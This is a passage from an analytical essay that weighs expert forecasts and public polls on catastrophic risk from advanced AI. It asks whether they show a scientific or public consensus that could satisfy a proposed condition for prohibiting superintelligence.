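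In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Estimates of danger also don't translate into agreement about policy. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Support for more safety research was much higher, at 72 per cent.

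Opinion may have shifted since then, though the evidence is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and that nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey, probably the same one, favoured slowing or stopping development. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

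The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked in May and June how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered separately for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans. Their median answers were:

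| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become. But these figures are medians, so they don't show how much opinion varied within each column. In their written comments, the forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

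Panels of experts can also disagree with each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the experts' implied total is lower. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 62 per cent chance, by 2050, of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates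 imply about a 15 per cent chance by 2031, even though this definition of disaster is much easier to meet.

None of these numbers measures risk. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, so there is no way to check whose estimates are reliable. The answers also depend on the wording of the question. The AI Impacts respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. Short-term forecasts can also go wrong quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 some model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, but METR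 reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

### Whether argument brings experts together

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament tested whether experts and superforecasters would come to agree after long discussion. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers, but the two groups barely converged. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent.

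A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. The groups disagreed less about whether AI could end badly than about how soon. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, a broader category that included large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried group put it at 40 per cent.

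Critics of the 2025 statement can take this as proof that its first condition amounts to a ban. If months of discussion barely change people's views, and even the evidence both sides would most like to see changes them little, consensus may never come. Defenders reply that disagreement among well-informed people about whether a technology might kill everyone is itself a reason for caution.

The tournament is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. Most superforecasters aren't AI scientists, so a gap between them and AI experts doesn't show that scientists can't agree among themselves. The participants also had only arguments to exchange. By contrast, biologists disagreed about recombinant DNA in 1974, and several years of experiments in contained laboratories led most of them to agree. The follow-up study is better evidence for the critics because it also asked about future findings,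 but it involved only 22 people, who were chosen because they disagreed.

The defenders' reply also has a gap, because disagreement is a reason for caution only if waiting makes things safer or teaches people something. The value of delay in the option-value example depended on the same condition.

### What would count as a consensus

Other fields don't share a single threshold for consensus. Medical researchers often use Delphi studies to agree on guidelines. In a 2014 review, Ivan Diamond and colleagues found that when these studies defined consensus as a percentage, they typically set it at 75 per cent. Climate science has a much stronger consensus, but its size depends on who counts as an expert. When Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists in 2009, 82 per cent said that human activity was a significant cause of global warming, as did 75 of the 77 specialists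 who published mostly on climate.

The same problem would be worse for AI. Many people who specialise in controlling advanced systems chose the subject because they were worried about it, and many others who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. If the threshold were 75 per cent of specialists, just over a quarter could keep the prohibition in place, so whoever drew up the list of specialists would have a lot of power.

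The strength of the evidence matters as well as the level of expert agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, grades the two separately. By that method, if specialists agreed from theory alone that a superintelligence would be safe, their agreement would be high but their evidence limited.

The AI Impacts results don't come close to a consensus on safety. Only 49 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10 per cent, and even that threshold is an extremely lenient reading of "safely".

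Even that comparison is loose, because the survey question was about the danger from AI in general, and the condition is about whether people could build a superintelligence safely. Two researchers could both estimate a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe this century for different reasons. One might put the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence at 5 per cent, and the chance of disaster if they do at 40 per cent. The other might put those chances at 80 per cent and 2.5 per cent. They would give the same answer in the survey, but only the second has much confidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

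Experts who disagree about the danger can therefore agree that nobody has yet shown how to avoid it. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), for example, experts acknowledged that they still disagreed about capabilities, risks and remedies, but they jointly stated that no existing technique provides "quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. In September 2026, OpenAI still called full safety cases for training an aspiration.

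If most specialists share that view, the condition is unmet because the evidence doesn't exist yet, not because they disagree irreconcilably about doom. A working method of control could persuade both researchers who think superintelligence is unlikely and those who expect it soon. Premise 3 concerns whether anyone can find such a method and test it on something other than a superintelligence, which can't be determined from surveys.

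### What the public would accept

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute, which was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, commissioned the poll to support its case.

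Tegmark summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people who were unsure or wanted regulation without a ban. At least 31 per cent of respondents chose neither the status quo nor the conditional ban.

The institute's descriptions of the 64 per cent also differ. The press release refers to scientific agreement that superintelligence is "safe and controllable", while the poll summary has "proven safe or controllable". Proof is a stricter demand than agreement, but "or" is looser than "and", since a system could be controllable and still dangerous in the wrong hands. People also use "proven safe" loosely. Someone might say it of a vaccine with known side effects and mean only that the risk is acceptable, while someone else might want a guarantee. To distinguish these views, a pollster would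 have to name a level of risk, for example by asking whether a one in 10,000 chance of losing control would be low enough.

Independent polls also find widespread worry. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was somewhat or very likely to escape human control. Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

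Reading the 53 per cent as a forecast would be a mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity by then must think this smaller disaster at least as likely. YouGov's question had no deadline, which might explain part of the difference, but some respondents may also have chosen "somewhat likely" to express worry.

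Survey results can differ widely even when the questions are similar. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to Portfolio. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the next 20 years and got 42 per cent. The experts surveyed by the two organisations gave almost identical answers, 56 and 57.5 per cent. Differences in the samples and the answer options may account for the gap in the public's results, since a rise of 25 points in a year would be surprising when the news about AI was mostly alarming.

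Few polls mention the drawbacks of caution. A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, polling by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI, and 65 per cent wanted American companies to hold back even if China didn't agree to. These results suggest that people still support caution when polls mention some of its drawbacks, though slower development is a much milder drawback than a prohibition that might last decades.

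Waiting could mean giving up large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A fairer test of public consent would ask people whether they would still wait if a ten-year delay meant that some patients died of diseases AI might have cured, and whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe to get those cures sooner. Many of the 64 per cent might give the same answer, but pollsters haven't yet asked them to choose between these risks and benefits.
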